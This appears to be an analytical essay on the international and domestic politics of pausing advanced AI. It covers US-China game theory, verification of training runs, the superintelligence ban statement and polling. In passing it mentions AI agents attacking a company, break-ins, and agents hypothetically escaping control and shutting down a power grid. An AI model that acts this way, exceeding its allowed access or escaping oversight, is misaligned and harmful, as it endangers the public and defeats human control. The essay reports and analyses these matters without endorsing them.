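Trump's government has also shown that it will stop an AI model it considers dangerous. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). It used export-control law because the United States had no law specific to AI safety. That same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Hacking is a much smaller risk than extinction, and the ban kept people from using two models without stopping research on their successors. Still, Trump evidently accepts that a president may halt AI for safety reasons, though he objects to a general rule that would slow the whole American industry.

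### American policy since Paris

This position is older than Amodei's essay. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a promising industry, and that buying technology from authoritarian regimes would make governments dependent on them. He also advised suspicion when a large, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may serve the company. Officials who agreed with him were unlikely to welcome a slowdown proposed by the head of Anthropic.

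Vance's colleagues have been equally firm about international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He rejected global governance again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. The endorsement was consistent with his position because the declaration is entirely voluntary and gave no international body power over American companies.

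American policy therefore rules out a world authority that could order Anthropic or OpenAI to stop, but not a treaty under which the United States and China limit themselves and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. Such a treaty could include a joint pause, although nothing Trump said in September suggested that he was seeking a treaty of this kind.

### Beijing's reply

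In an editorial on the essay on 13 September, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said its true agenda was to curb China's development and exclude the country from AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry's response was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on Monday that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

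The commerce ministry made its accusation about American "technological hegemony" on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Some coverage nonetheless describes the accusation as aimed at Amodei, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presents it as a response to his essay. The ministry was answering American agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. It called distillation a common practice that American companies also use. In the same statement it offered to hold talks on AI as equals, which the two presidents had already agreed to do.

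The *Global Times* also interviewed three researchers, and People's Daily Online reprinted its report as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and faces growing competition from cheap Chinese open ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said investors and officials treat a company whose product might decide the future of civilisation as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

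Xiao and Liu made the same capture argument as Sacks on the right and Karpf on the left, but in their version the competitors who lose out are Chinese companies.

Xiang's charge relies more directly on what Amodei wrote. Amodei had asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Nuclear powers have often tried to slow a rival while negotiating with it, but a government that does both has to offer the rival something, and Amodei's plan offered China little apart from a lower risk of disaster. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute posed the question that Chinese officials would ask: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting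 its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The *Global Times* editorial also said that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. This is plausible if China is excluded from safety research, because developers who can't learn from one another's accidents will repeat them. It is much less plausible if China is denied chips, since a company with fewer chips will probably take longer to build anything dangerous.

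### Whether both can be right

Trump said Amodei's essay would help China and the *Global Times* said it would help the United States, partly because they were reacting to different parts of it. Slowing American companies alone would let China catch up, while tightening American chip controls alone would leave China further behind. Amodei proposed both, and he tied the amount of slowing to the size of the American lead so that China would not overtake. The *Global Times* therefore read him more accurately than Trump did. Trump's complaint applies to a pause that binds only American companies, which Amodei also opposes.

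Trump has not always protected the American lead in AI. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Chinese companies can use the chips to train competing models, so a president who thinks that whoever wins in AI wins overall has a better reason to block that sale than to block safety rules.

His government became stricter on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". The department said companies were at high risk of diverting advanced chips to China through Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and it required export licences for shipments to companies there, according to 蔺 (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened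 countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Two months after the essay, the US government had acted on one of the restrictions Amodei wanted for China but not on the slowdown he wanted for American companies. Whatever the government's motives, the *Global Times* had told its readers to expect roughly this. The rule also applies to five countries that are rivals of neither Washington nor Beijing, two of which, Brazil and Indonesia, belong to BRICS.

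### European doubts

European governments objected that a slowdown would keep them behind. They had less reason to fear that it would help a rival, since they have no lead to lose. IT之家's *美国AI巨头提议开发减速，欧洲同行和政界并不认同* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, collects the reactions. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could see the self-interest in making everyone behind slow down so that the leaders could stay first. Germany's digital ministry said stopping AI was unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on. The head of Germany's AI industry association called the debate meaningless for European companies, which first had to catch up.

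Amodei had not asked anyone to stop AI, least of all companies far from the frontier. Like the German ministry, he rejects a halt. Lescure's point still stands, but it is about motive and depends on the terms of the limit. A limit that applies only above a certain level lets followers catch up, as an earlier calculation for poorer countries showed. A French government that wants Mistral, the leading French AI company, to reach the frontier could therefore gain from a ceiling on American models, provided Mistral had a say in what happened once it got there.

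Mistral accused established companies of using the moment to secure their position, though it has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He opposed slowing down but supported Amodei's idea of putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.

Chinese state media used the European criticism. Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026) quoted Lescure, Mistral and several others under a headline about American self-interest. It left out that Europeans see Mistral as their best hope of challenging both Chinese and American dominance. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, concluded that the American, Chinese and European responses left little common ground for a coordinated slowdown.

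### Sovereignty as a reason for joint limits

All these governments used sovereignty as a reason to refuse a slowdown. India made a similar argument at the United Nations later in September, when its foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. That is a reasonable aim for a country of 1.4 billion people with its own languages, laws and technology companies. The position also fits India's long-standing objection to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

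That month, Finland and Norway appealed for shared controls on frontier models, with the backing of 22 leaders. Their appeal shows that the same value can also be a reason to support such controls. Neither country builds frontier models, so a purely national policy would do little to protect them from a dangerous one. If AI agents that escaped from an American or Chinese company shut down Norway's power grid, Norway's right to regulate its own companies would not help. A small country can control what happens on its territory only if larger countries accept limits on what they do at home.

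Norway has been in this position before. From the 1960s, Norwegian scientists found that sulphur from British and other European power stations was making rain acidic and killing fish in Norwegian lakes. Norway could not fix this by regulating its own chimneys, so it pressed for an international agreement. In 1979, countries on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. Britain and the United States then stayed out of the 1985 protocol requiring 30% cuts in sulphur emissions, which shows how much such an appeal depends on the largest polluters.

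India's claim and the Nordic appeal conflict less than they seem to. India could design its own models, in its own languages and under its own laws, while accepting a common limit on the most dangerous systems, much as a country can set its own energy policy but may not spread fallout over its neighbours. The two do conflict if an Indian company reaches the frontier, because India would then have to decide whether an outside inspector may tell it to wait. The United States and China face that question now.

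### A two-state game

A simple game shows how much the answer depends on a government's estimate of the danger. Suppose that the United States and China each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. If no catastrophe happens, they receive these payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
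| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lone racer does best, because it dominates the technology. If both race, they spend heavily, cut corners and gain little on each other. Suppose also that any race, by one country or both, has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe worth −100 to each. A joint pause carries no such risk. The average payoffs are then:

- 3 for each country if both pause;
- 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 5 − 105*p*, for a country that races alone;
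- −100*p* for a country that pauses while the other races;
- (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*, for each country if both race.

Racing alone beats a joint pause only if 5 − 105*p* is greater than 3, so *p* must be below 2/105, or about 1.9%. Below that, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 or less, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

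Once *p* exceeds 1.9%, a joint pause becomes stable, because a government that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. But a government that expects its rival to race still does best by racing at every value of *p* below 100%, since 1 − 101*p* is then greater than −100*p*. The catastrophe is equally likely whether one country races or both do, so a government that can't stop its rival may as well compete for the prize. A joint race is therefore also stable, and the countries can get stuck in it even if both know that a joint pause would be better.

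Which outcome they reach depends on how much each government trusts the other to pause. When *p* is above 1.9%, a government that assigns probability *q* to its rival pausing does better by pausing too if *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(104*p* − 1).

| Probability of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Pausing alone | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
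| 1% | 3.95 | −0.01 | −1 | No amount is enough |
| 2% | 2.9 | −1.02 | −2 | 91% |
| 5% | −0.25 | −4.05 | −5 | 23% |
| 10% | −5.5 | −9.1 | −10 | 10% |

Whether a government should pause depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks AI is. If it puts the risk at 2%, it should pause only if it is almost sure its rival will too. At 10%, it should pause even if its rival will probably race, because joining the race would gain it so little.

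Each government also has to guess what the other believes. Suppose Chinese officials put the risk at 5%. They would join a pause if they thought the United States had at least a one-in-four chance of keeping it. But they have heard the American president call the danger a hoax and say he wants to win. On this evidence they should race, even if they think he is wrong about the danger.

Chinese officials have said more about losing control of AI than Trump has. ABC News mentions a recent article in which the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In China, though, "security" also covers threats to Communist Party rule, so the article may be weak evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

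### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the results are sensitive to some of them. If the payoff for a catastrophe is −1,000 instead of −100, racing alone beats a joint pause only when *p* is below about 0.2%. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than losing the race would therefore hardly ever want to race.

The value assigned to losing matters even more for trust. In the game, a country that pauses while its rival wins scores 0. But Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world, and many people in China presumably feel much the same about American dominance. If being dominated is worth −50, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% needs to be about 94% sure that its rival will pause, compared with 23% if it is worth 0. At a risk of 10%, it still needs to be about 84% sure. No American president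 or Chinese leader would be that sure of the other's promise with nothing to back it up. Writers who warn about both misaligned AI and foreign domination, as Amodei does, should therefore care more about verification than those who fear only misaligned AI.

The two countries are also unequal. Trump thinks the United States is winning, so he may expect a two-way race to be worth 4 to him rather than 1. He would then prefer the race to even a perfectly reliable joint pause unless he put the risk above about 1%. This is probably closer to his actual reasoning than the symmetrical game, and it means better inspection alone would not persuade him.

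Another simplification favours the pessimists. In the game, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In reality two racing countries would probably cut more corners than one. Suppose that one racer brings a 5% risk and two bring 6%. Pausing alone is then worth −5, and joining the race is worth slightly less, at −5.06, so a government should pause even though its rival is racing. An increase of about one percentage point is enough to reverse the game's bleakest result. (If a government thinks its own developers are more careful than the rival's, and that it could get there first, it may believe that joining the race reduces the danger, and then the argument runs the other way.)

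Washington and Beijing can each slow down a little, see what the other does, and speed up again, whereas the game gives them a single choice, made without knowing the other's. A government that would notice cheating within a month risks losing a month rather than everything. The game also leaves out other countries that might race while the two pause, and companies that might defy or mislead their own governments. In the game, a pause also stays safe however people use the time.

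### Verification

With these additions, belief in the danger seems to matter less, and information about the rival more. Suppose that both countries have agreed to pause and that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheater who is caught gets only the payoff of a joint race. Even for a government that thinks there is no danger, cheating brings 5 − 4*d* on average, which is less than the 3 it gets from a joint pause if *d* is above one half. At a 1% risk, inspectors need to catch only about a quarter of cheats. Good inspection can therefore keep a sceptic in a pause, but only if the sceptic prefers a joint pause to a joint race, so it wouldn't keep Trump in one if he expects to win the race.

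Arms control gives some evidence that being able to verify compliance matters in practice. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, while some of its officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, although they did not trust each other much more than they had in 1972.

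An AI pause is in one respect easier to verify than a ban on germ weapons, because large data centres are hard to hide. Each government would declare its data centres, and the other would compare the list with satellite images, power use and chip sales. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could rerun small pieces of it and check the results against the fingerprints. They could catch a hidden run this way without watching everything, but the method needs hardware changes and careful protection of trade secrets.

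Verification would not catch researchers who devise better algorithms on a whiteboard or test them on a few ordinary computers. A verifiable pause would therefore mostly be a pause in large training runs. Missiles were easier to verify because a country needs more than a new idea to build one.

American chip controls make verification harder in some ways. A Chinese company that trains models on smuggled chips can't show them to inspectors without admitting how it got them. Controls also encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, whose sales American officials find harder to track. But controls also limit how many chips China could hide. The United States could offer to sell China chips that go only into inspected data centres. That would give a concrete answer to Lee's question about cooperation, since China would gain computing power by accepting inspection. China might then end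 the inspections and keep the chips, so the first sales would have to be small.

### The December call for a global pause

In early December Amodei went further than he had in September, saying that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", the world should do it, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). A week earlier he had called pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He still thought such an agreement was very unlikely, especially a lasting one, but said "we should try".

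On 8 December reporters asked China's foreign ministry about this. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus. She said governments should find the appropriate level of regulation and quickly improve measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control". Her answer was friendlier than the ministry's September complaint about fearmongering, and she treated loss of control as a real problem. But she neither accepted nor rejected a pause, and did not offer to admit inspectors.

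The two governments also want to negotiate in different forums. Chinese officials usually use "multilateralism" to mean the United Nations, where every country has a voice, and the Trump administration refuses to give international bodies control over AI. A treaty between the two countries alone would avoid the American objection, but China could hardly call it multilateral. They could settle inspections between themselves first and invite other countries to join later, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

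Amodei has not dropped the proposal that first offended Chinese officials. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted a halt would last and preferred broader measures to slow AI, including controls on chip exports and limits on distillation. Chinese negotiators would therefore want to know whether those controls would end when a verified pause began.

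## The alliance of left and right against superintelligence

Political enemies in the United States have signed the same demand to ban superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that a group including Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, called for the ban on 22 October 2025. Eleven months later, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke from the same stage.

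### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2023 letter, organised the call. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

1. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
2. The public must strongly support building it.

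A short preface gives the reasons. Extinction comes last, after economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, and risks to national security.

More than 50,000 people signed soon after the launch. By late July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, so the current total is uncertain.

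The range of signatories is more unusual than their number. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

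The signatories don't all understand the sentence the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and "completely unnecessary". Proof that scientists could control such a machine would remove Russell's objection but not Moore's. Moore could still sign because the second condition lets the public refuse a machine that scientists consider safe.

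### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026 the institute expanded the sentence into a programme. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how a coalition wrote a declaration in several workshops and met in New Orleans in January to ratify it. The organisers invited unions, civil-society organisations and religious groups but left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

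*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings:

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Off-switches; no systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No monopolies or bailouts; broadly shared prosperity |
| Protecting the human experience | Chatbot testing before release, as for drugs; labels on AI content; no emotional exploitation of children |
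| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; control over personal data; freedom of speech and religion |
| Responsibility of AI companies | Legal liability; criminal penalties for executives in some cases |

One principle in the declaration repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word, but the word "extinction" does not appear. The nearest equivalent is a principle that AI must not irreversibly limit people's agency over their future, which resembles the second half of the usual definition of existential risk. Most of the declaration is about harms short of extinction. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions.

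By 5 December 2026, more than 900 people and 313 organisations had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The early endorsers included the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Only the institute signed the preamble. The other signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the 33 principles, so a signature doesn't show that someone accepts all of them.

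### Supporters of an American ban

On the left, the leading supporters of a US ban are Sanders and Greg Casar, who introduced the bill in September. On the right, Bannon, Beck and Moore have called for a prohibition by signing the 2025 statement, though signing it didn't commit them to Sanders's bill.

Sanders and Bannon appeared together on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the institute also organised. Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" (Shepard and Birnbaum's *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026). Religious leaders spoke too, as did parents whose children had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots (NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026).

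Some other Republicans want narrower limits. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called in November for a moratorium on data centres and urged his colleagues to act before they lost their Senate majority in January, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Earlier in the year, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed requiring data centres to bring their own power supply so that households would not pay for it. A person can support both measures because of electricity bills, without having any view about superintelligence.

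### Dignity, family and work

Some conservatives accept the extinction argument. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) writes that the end of civilisation "has gotten a little more thinkable". He cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the odds of a species-ending catastrophe above 10 percent. But conservatives and religious leaders also make arguments that would apply even if those odds were zero.

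The first argument is about dignity. In Jewish and Christian teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, whatever they can or can't do. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican published in January 2025, denies that a person's worth depends on skills or achievements. On this view, a machine that outperformed everyone would not reduce anyone's worth. The argument for limits therefore also depends on a prediction, which nonbelievers can share, that employers and governments will treat people as surplus once machines do their work better.

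The arguments about family and work are more concrete. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. A chatbot that a lonely child prefers to her parents would be an example, even if it worked exactly as its makers intended. Paid work matters in this tradition partly because it lets people support a family and be useful to their neighbours. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), by Southern Baptist leaders and other evangelicals, says that people should not use AI as a reason to pursue lives of pure leisure, even if it made them rich enough.

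A third argument is against rule by unelected technologists. Bannon told the assembly that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". C. S. Lewis, a Christian writer whom many conservatives admire, made a more general version of this argument in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people hold over others. On this view, perfect control of an AI would make the problem worse, because the few who controlled it would have more power over everyone else.

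The last argument is that some things are not for people to make. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people who look to AI for what they should seek in God end up worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. The limit is hard to define. Moore wants developers to build powerful AI tools quickly to cure diseases, and a cure is also a human invention. He therefore has to distinguish tools that people direct from machines that take over their judgement, and many AI agents already fall between the two.

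Religious belief can make the extinction argument less persuasive. The 2019 evangelical statement says Christians do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. Someone who believes this may doubt that machines will kill everyone but still want laws to protect families. The Vatican takes the danger more seriously, and *Antiqua et Nova* mentions AI's possible threat to human survival in its discussion of weapons.

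Conservatives and socialists both complain about oligarchs but explain the problem differently. Socialists blame private ownership and competition. Pope Leo XIII defended just wages and workers' associations in *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on labour, but he rejected socialism and called private property a natural right. When the present pope took the name Leo XIV in 2025, he cited that encyclical and the challenge of AI to "human dignity, justice and labour". A Catholic in this tradition might want owners to respect workers and families, while a socialist would want to replace the owners.

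The arguments also differ in what would satisfy the people who make them:

| Argument | Main danger | If developers proved they could control superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Machines escape control | The objection goes away |
| Socialist | Owners take the gains and the power | It remains until the public shares both |
| Conservative | Machines displace workers, parents and communities | It remains |
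| Limits on making | People build what they have no right to build | It remains, perhaps permanently |

### The quarrel on the right

These arguments divide Trump's coalition. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between technology companies and supporters of the traditional family. She argued that technology could help parents by making it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children. That is a reasonable case for some uses of AI. In the 2026 essay *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett replies that the alliance collapsed within a year because the two sides had incompatible ideas of what a person is. The technologists want to overcome human limits, while the traditionalists think a good life depends on accepting some of them.

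In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) divides conservatives into three camps. One camp, which he calls the Skeptics, is mostly religious or populist and sees more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. He places Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah in this camp. Nicastro finds their proposals "sometimes vague", especially on jobs, probably because protecting workers from AI means telling employers what they may automate, which Republicans have usually opposed.

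The two sides debated in Dallas on 9 September, when Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Bannon's programme *War Room*, argued against Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, reports that Allen called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already invaded other companies. Allen was describing the summer's break-ins, which Sanders also cites, in the language of the right's campaign against immigration.

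Trump and the Republican leaders in Congress oppose the alliance. Trump called the danger a hoax the day before the assembly, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the day that a moratorium would make the United States lose the race with China. Bannon tried to sidestep this by saying he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion" of the president but were trying to rise above partisanship.

### Agreement without a shared reason

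In sociologists' terms, the signatories agree on a remedy but not on a diagnosis. People have reached this kind of agreement before. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the 1940s, reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called such settlements "incompletely theorized agreements".

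The 2025 statement makes it easy for left and right to ally. It calls for a ban on something that doesn't yet exist, so most signatories give up nothing they now have. It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. Its two conditions also let each group expect the outcome it prefers, since a scientist can expect a safe superintelligence while an evangelical can expect the public to refuse one.

Shared words can also hide disagreement. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics, Gage (2026) notes that "safety" means preventing extinction to one faction and preventing discrimination to another. A third faction, which she calls AI populists, cares mainly about who holds power and sees present harms partly as a way to win support for larger demands about wealth.

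In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Donald Kendal of the free-market Heartland Institute argues that when a democratic socialist and a free-market conservative see the same problem, the signs of it are probably too obvious to ignore. Such agreement is somewhat persuasive evidence about things people can see for themselves, such as the power of technology companies. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because neither Sanders nor Bannon has studied the question independently. Both rely on warnings from much the same group of researchers and executives, and one organisation arranged the statement, the declaration and the assembly.

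### Where the alliance divides

The disagreements begin with who should regulate. Sanders wants Congress to create a department that approves models. Bannon prefers executive action by Trump because he considers legislation complicated and slow. His method depends on a president who rejects the premise. It also fits badly with the declaration, under which major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support rather than "unilateral corporate or government decree". Kendal shares Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and unaccountable companies but is reluctant to call for new regulations. He worries that officials would use broader powers to impose their own values, and he would build constitutional protections such as free speech and due process into AI systems.

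The declaration asks for prosperity to be "shared broadly" but doesn't mention public ownership. Sharing prosperity could mean a public fund like the one Sanders proposed in June, or lower prices and higher wages. Bannon complains that AI executives want to "socialize all the risk" and keep the profits. A government could respond by refusing to bail companies out, as the declaration demands, or by taking a share of the profits, which a free-market conservative would dislike. The division doesn't follow party lines exactly. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have had officials study options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

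The two speakers contradicted each other on China within the hour. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, whereas Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Their positions overlap a little, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. But Sanders's plan ultimately depends on Chinese cooperation, which Bannon doesn't want to seek. If China could build superintelligence with its own chips, Bannon's quarantine would not stop it, and an American ban would have the result Johnson fears.

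The allies could divide most over what companies may build after a pause, because they would have to live with the result. Nearly all of them want "tools". Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, says the world can build controllable tools that cure diseases and advance science. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would require licences before development and again before release, and would halt recursive self-improvement. Those rules would satisfy many people who fear extinction. They would still permit a reliable program that reads X-rays, which Moore might welcome and a radiologists' union might oppose. They would also permit an obedient AI companion, which a parent in the coalition might find worse than a program that replaces radiologists.

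People who agree that AI could cause human extinction can still disagree about how to prevent it. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay in the lead. It would be hard to persuade either Sanders or Bannon to support the second strategy, because it means trusting an AI company.

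### Is the demand too vague to legislate?

As soon as the 2025 statement appeared, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that nobody could turn it into policy. It doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus, whose public must agree, or who decides that both conditions hold. He also argued that scientists would need an approved institution in which to learn how to build superintelligence safely. This would probably be a government body with a monopoly, which he considered dangerous in itself. Conservatives who signed because they fear concentrated power have particular reason to take this concern seriously.

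Supporters can reply that a public demand doesn't have to be written as a law. Campaigners usually agree on an aim first and leave the drafting to legislators, and Sanders and Casar did turn this aim into a bill with definitions, penalties and a regulator. But the critics also have some support, because the agreement began to weaken once the bill's text was available. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the declaration, including its call for a prohibition, yet its head, the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, had reservations about the bill.

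The campaign against human cloning is a discouraging precedent. After 2001 almost everyone in American politics opposed cloning a baby. Religious conservatives and some left-wing critics of biotechnology, such as Jeremy Rifkin, also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, but many scientists and senators wanted to permit it. The House twice passed a ban on both, the Senate never did, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. Negotiations at the United Nations failed over the same disagreement and ended in 2005 with a nonbinding declaration. There was little money in cloning people, so the lack of an American law has mattered less than it would for superintelligence.

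The November 2026 elections gave the alliance some encouragement. Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, written for the Future of Life Institute, said voters in conservative and liberal states alike had embraced candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Gage reports that two populist campaign groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost, and that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But political committees that favour safety rules or restrictions on AI companies had spent $44.4 million, while committees that favour faster development had spent $27.9 million. Hiscott and Hendrycks think it is unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress, since more voters cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. The ballot measures are firmer evidence, but of opposition to data centres, which people could share without having a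 common position on superintelligence.

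## What surveys show about support for a pause

Few people vote on the issue of superintelligence, so election results are a poor measure of public opinion about it, but pollsters have asked about it directly. Their results can look contradictory. In June 2026, for example, 63% of a sample of American voters chose to halt the development of more powerful AI when offered one alternative, but only 21% did when offered a different one.

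### The September 2026 poll

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for *Politico*. Ibrahim reports that about half said "AI is now good enough" and supported a pause to reduce the risks. In every country, more people wanted to pause than to continue. The firm also asked respondents whether their own country should be willing to fall behind others in developing AI.

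| Country | Pause more advanced AI | Be willing to fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51% | 53% |
| Canada | 50% | 53% |
| France | 48% | 43% |
| United States | 48% | 43% |
| Spain | 47% | 42% |
| Germany | 45% | 45% |

A random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so most of the differences between countries in the first column could be due to chance. In the second column, the prospect of falling behind seems to put off some Americans, French and Spaniards but not Britons or Canadians. In the United States, 37% said the country should not let itself fall behind.

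Many more Americans believe in the danger than want a pause. According to Ibrahim, 78% said there was a risk that advanced AI could "destroy humanity", and only 7% said there was none. So at least 30% saw some risk but did not choose a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites *Politico*'s polling, in which a lower share, 63%, saw "a real possibility" of this. A person who puts the risk at one in a thousand could agree that it exists but hesitate to call it a real possibility. The poll also found that 51% of Americans thought industry leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe their warnings, which bears on the charge that such warnings are marketing.

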